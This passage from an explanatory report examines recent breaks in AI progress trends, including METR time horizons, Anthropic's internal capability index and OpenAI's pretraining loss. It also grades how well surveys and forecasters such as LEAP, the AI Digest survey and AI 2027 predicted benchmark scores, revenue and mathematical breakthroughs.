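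METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months. Later estimates for models released since 2024 put the doubling time at about half that, which raises annual growth from 3.3-fold to almost 11-fold. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a smaller acceleration in time horizons, 40% from October 2024, which would shorten the doubling time only to five months. It also reports a 90% acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from April 2024.

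Some of the speed-up in time horizons could be an artefact. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The AI systems found tasks that take people 30 minutes barely harder than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. While the best models' horizons were below 30 minutes, they would have risen quickly even if the models' ability was improving at a constant rate. But the scale is close to linear above 30 minutes, so this can't explain why horizons kept growing fast after that.

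Errors in the human completion times matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that such errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged, but an error that grew with the length of the task would change it, for instance if METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for that.

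### The disputed speed-up of 2026

In November 2026 METR reported on progress inside Anthropic, the developer of Claude. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), capabilities there grew about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. The published measure is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders must rely largely on one graph.

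That graph can be read in several ways. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares two estimates that Anthropic published earlier in the year. If the break came with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it came with Opus 4.6, in February 2026, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The larger figure depends heavily on the two months before Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which scored far above the old line. A jump is easy to mistake for a very steep slope over so short a period. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well.

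There may not have been a second industry-wide break. In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist argues that each leading developer sped up once, by a factor of about two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic got the same boost from large-scale training of reasoning models, but later.

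The cause of the speed-up matters because AI that helps with research could lead to better AI, which could then speed up research further. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in the spring jump to human research, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. By November, METR thought AI was probably causing most of the continuing speed-up, but METR redacted its reasons.

Cotra estimates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace of progress. Because progress also depends on computing power, algorithms might have to improve two to three times as fast. If the pace of algorithmic improvement depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, it rises with the square root of labour, so AI would have to make that labour four to nine times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. If the factor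 keeps growing as AI improves, progress will keep accelerating, and a forecaster who adjusts only once to the faster pace will soon underestimate it again.

The sharpest break is in OpenAI's data on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, looked at OpenAI's log-perplexity figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's code. Log-perplexity is the average log score of a model's predictions, and lower is better. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

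An ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the score changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep slope is a jump spread over several months and should flatten out, and forecasts that extend it will be wrong, as were forecasts that extended the earlier trend.

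The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. Starting with GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models split text into pieces, which can make average scores hard to compare. That change could have hidden some earlier progress and so exaggerated the ratio of 7.1. But it came in 2024, so it can't by itself explain a fall that began in 2026.

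A lower loss also doesn't directly mean a more capable model. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) gives an example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The 2024 break therefore barely showed in the loss. The 2026 break doesn't appear in the ECI or in another index, MCI, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output to reach better answers.

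An index's results also depend on which tasks it includes. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's differed in spring 2026 because Anthropic's contains more programming and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's relies more on hard mathematics.

| Measure | Date of break | What changed | Kind of break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 2024 | Growth about 90% faster | Change of slope, probably with a jump |
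| METR time horizon | 2024 | Doubling time fell from seven months to about half that | Change of slope on a logarithmic scale |
| Anthropic's index | Late 2025 or early 2026 | Growth 1.9 or 4.3 times as fast | Change of slope, jump or both |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | Fell seven times as fast | Change of slope, or a slow jump if OpenAI was catching up |

There is strong evidence that the pace of AI progress changed in 2024, at least in mathematics and programming. There is also good evidence that Anthropic sped up in 2026, but it doesn't settle why, or whether the whole field sped up too.

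### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict how AI would change during 2025. Most of the 421 participants came through its newsletter and social media posts. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table shows some results from Epoch AI's analysis. Starting scores include the o3 model's results where those were higher.

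| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
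| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks and reasonably close on two more. It was much too low on Cybench, where some participants seem to have neglected the existing trend or expected developers to hide high scores.

The revenue forecast was only about half the outcome, partly because it started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If participants had multiplied that by the same factor of 3.4, they would have forecast about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains about half of the miss, measured as a ratio. The rest came from revenue growing nearly 4.8-fold in a year, when many participants had assumed it would double or triple.

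Participants also put probabilities on whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three related questions are far too few to judge anyone by, but these forecasts were less accurate than the benchmark medians might suggest.

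Over a year of well-chosen questions, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted outcomes about as accurately as people who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results therefore gave almost no reason to prefer one view to the other, even though the two groups would give a government very different advice. If the first group is right, the government has only a few years to prepare.

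The groups' predictions differed, with the early group expecting higher benchmark scores. If one group had predicted 50% on FrontierMath and the other 31%, for example, the actual score of 40.7% would have left them with nearly equal errors in opposite directions. Epoch AI also points out that people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about what high scores imply. Someone may have long timelines because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to useful work, and no benchmark result will prove them wrong.

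The survey is also a weak test of judgment about turning points, because reasoning models had already arrived when it took place. To forecast accurately, participants mainly had to expect the faster trend to continue.

### Forecasts that were too slow

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and others. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the panel's forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened.

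- **FrontierMath.** Todd predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
- **LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark.** Todd's forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was well above the average of experts, superforecasters and the public. The score reached 53% a year early.
- **Time horizon at 80% reliability.** Most participants expected three hours by the end of 2026, but models got there in April. Todd had said six.
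- **AI at work.** Most participants expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The figure was 5.7%.
- **Revenue.** Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. They passed $100 billion by July.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

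Todd gives two main reasons for being too slow. One is that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so many of Todd's forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one. That is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty about a change in trend, but it guarantees an error whichever trend holds.

The other reason has nothing to do with breaks. Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Epoch AI's mathematics index uses a similar idea, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on ability through

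ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

where p is the chance of success, θ is the model's ability, and a and b describe the question. On the left-hand scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is 0.71, from 10% to 20% is 0.81, and from 10% to 12% only 0.20. Someone who expects a benchmark to gain the same number of percentage points each year will therefore be far too slow in the middle of its range, even if ability grows at a constant rate.

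The same conversion makes it harder to tell whether progress on FrontierMath sped up. The rise from 40% to 94% is 3.2 on this scale and took nine months. The earlier rise, from 24% to 40% during 2025, is only 0.7, but it is 3.5 if counted from the 2% score before o3. Progress therefore seems to have become much faster only if o3's gain is left out of the earlier period.

On at least one question, superforecasters expected faster AI progress than experts or the public did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a LEAP survey from February 2026 on when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on that benchmark. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. AI systems had probably matched the score by July but have not yet clearly beaten it, so the superforecasters may still prove roughly right.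 Many of them had said that the benchmark's design would make an early AI win more likely, and that such a win wouldn't show much about genuine forecasting skill.

### Mathematics

The largest surprise concerned the Millennium Prize problems, seven math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, cited by Todd, the median estimate was that AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind in about 2054. Todd put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year at 5%.

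In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution its AI agents had found to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof the next day.

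The researchers' median of 2054 left room for an early solution, although it sounds far worse than the other forecasts because it is a date almost three decades too late. Someone who assumed an equal chance every year and reached 50% in 2054 would have given about 4% to a solution by September 2026. So all three forecasts gave roughly 4% to 7% to an event that then happened. The 2026 forecasters' error is the hardest to excuse, because they answered a few months beforehand and had seen the faster trend.

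The two proofs are best counted as one surprise, like the AI results in the 2022 tournament, because a forecaster who misjudged AI's mathematical ability would miss both. Todd had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Forecasts about either ability alone would not have revealed this mistaken belief about how the two are connected.

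A few people did expect rapid progress. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who predicted it in July 2025, when the AI critic Gary Marcus called the idea "pure fantasy". As with recessions, though, one correct prediction is little evidence of a forecaster's general judgment.

### People who forecast a speed-up

Forecasts of acceleration itself are a better test of judgment about turning points. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight people with expertise in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. It measures how much more computing power developers would have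 needed to match a newer model using older methods.

The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When told to assume that AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the experts said 20.5% and the superforecasters said 18%. The groups therefore disagreed mostly about whether AI would become that capable, and much less about what would follow.

The question is still open. If effective compute grew at twice its earlier rate for one year, it would have to grow at four times that rate the next year to qualify. A yes would favour the experts by 2.5 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.15 to 1. The medians are also fragile because there were 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

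Even a clear answer would not settle most of the dispute about danger. METR also asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year. The experts' medians were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold speed-up, but a gap remained.

The best-known forecast of acceleration is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and progress becomes much faster. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that actual progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The top score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%, but OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted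 $18 billion. By July 2026, new data had raised the overall estimate to about 75%.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's rapid takeoff would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the range later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

METR then estimated, in its report on Anthropic, that the pace of progress there had doubled, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a ratio scale, that implies a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times (2^0.8), which put Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called this speed-up "very unexpected". Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their own model forecasts had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November.

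If 1.7 is right, that forecast has a log score above 3.2, slightly worse than the 3.0 for the 5% forecast about Millennium problems. So people known for predicting acceleration were about as surprised by its timing as other forecasters were by the mathematics. They deserve credit for describing the mechanism in advance, but they couldn't infer from it when the acceleration would begin.

The figure of 1.7 is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3. At the low end, AI's share would be only about 1.2, and the miss might largely disappear. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic was simply late to benefit from reasoning models, AI's share could be even smaller.

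Within days of the report, every forecaster in the group expected that AI able to replace a leading company's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. Outsiders can't see the main evidence in the report that prompted the change. Updating this quickly is valuable if Anthropic's speed-up comes from AI and continues, but the forecasters have moved too far if it was a one-off jump.

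### Judgment about breaks, or a constant lean?

Every break in trend in the table above was towards faster progress, so a forecaster who always expected AI to beat the trend would have looked good since 2024 without knowing anything about when or why trends change.

Suppose an index gains 15.5 points in an ordinary year and 28.8 in a fast one, as in one of the estimates for Anthropic. A trend follower always predicts 15.5 and an optimist always predicts 20, and neither can tell which year will be fast. Over one ordinary year and one fast year, the squared errors total 98 for the optimist and 177 for the trend follower. The trend follower has the smaller total only if there are at least five ordinary years for every fast one.

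A forecaster shows judgment about breaks in a trend by correctly predicting when progress will be faster than the trend and when it will be slower. The available records contain little evidence of this. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025, and its team had moved their expectations later by the time Anthropic's speed-up surprised them. Todd's forecasts improved after the end of 2025, when the faster trend had already lasted more than a year. Recognising a break while others still doubt it is useful, but it is a different skill from predicting one.

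Expecting fast progress can also lead to wrong forecasts when a question has a deadline. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent predictions that have come due, four of which missed. The misses included predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The website selects "the loudest" predictions, so the tally isn't a fair sample. But Todd thinks that when AI company leaders said something would happen in six months, assuming it would take six to 18 months worked quite well. Both assessments can be true, because a prediction that comes true a year late still counts as wrong on a yes-or-no question.

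Optimism about technical progress may not help forecasters with other subjects. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records on AI earned them largely by expecting straight lines on logarithmic graphs to continue. In 2021 Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots and AI agents, but also predicted that AI would split the internet into ideological camps and produce far more propaganda than it has. *AI 2027* similarly described China centralising its AI developers by mid-2026, but several still compete independently. Nardo expects politics and the economy to matter more from now on, and forecasters have no trend line for how voters will react to job losses.

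Alexander, discussing why methods that work elsewhere seem to break down on AI, reports that some experts don't accept that forecasters have failed at all. There is a case for their view. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, and the Millennium problems attract attention because AI solved two of them, so judging forecasters by these problems risks the forecaster's dilemma again. The AI Digest medians were mostly good. In an earlier survey, from 2016, AI researchers made forecasts about 32 milestones, and about six years later Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that those forecasts had been "just right".

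The main difficulty for this view is that the forecasts keep erring in the same direction. Superforecasters underestimated AI test scores in the 2022 tournament and again in LEAP, and Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress every year. The same surprises affect many questions within a year, so counting years is safer than counting questions. An unbiased forecaster would underestimate progress in about half of all years, and in three consecutive years one time in eight, so the pattern suggests bias but doesn't prove it. The size of some misses is harder to excuse. FrontierMath scores in September 2026 came close to the level that Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, had expected in 2030.
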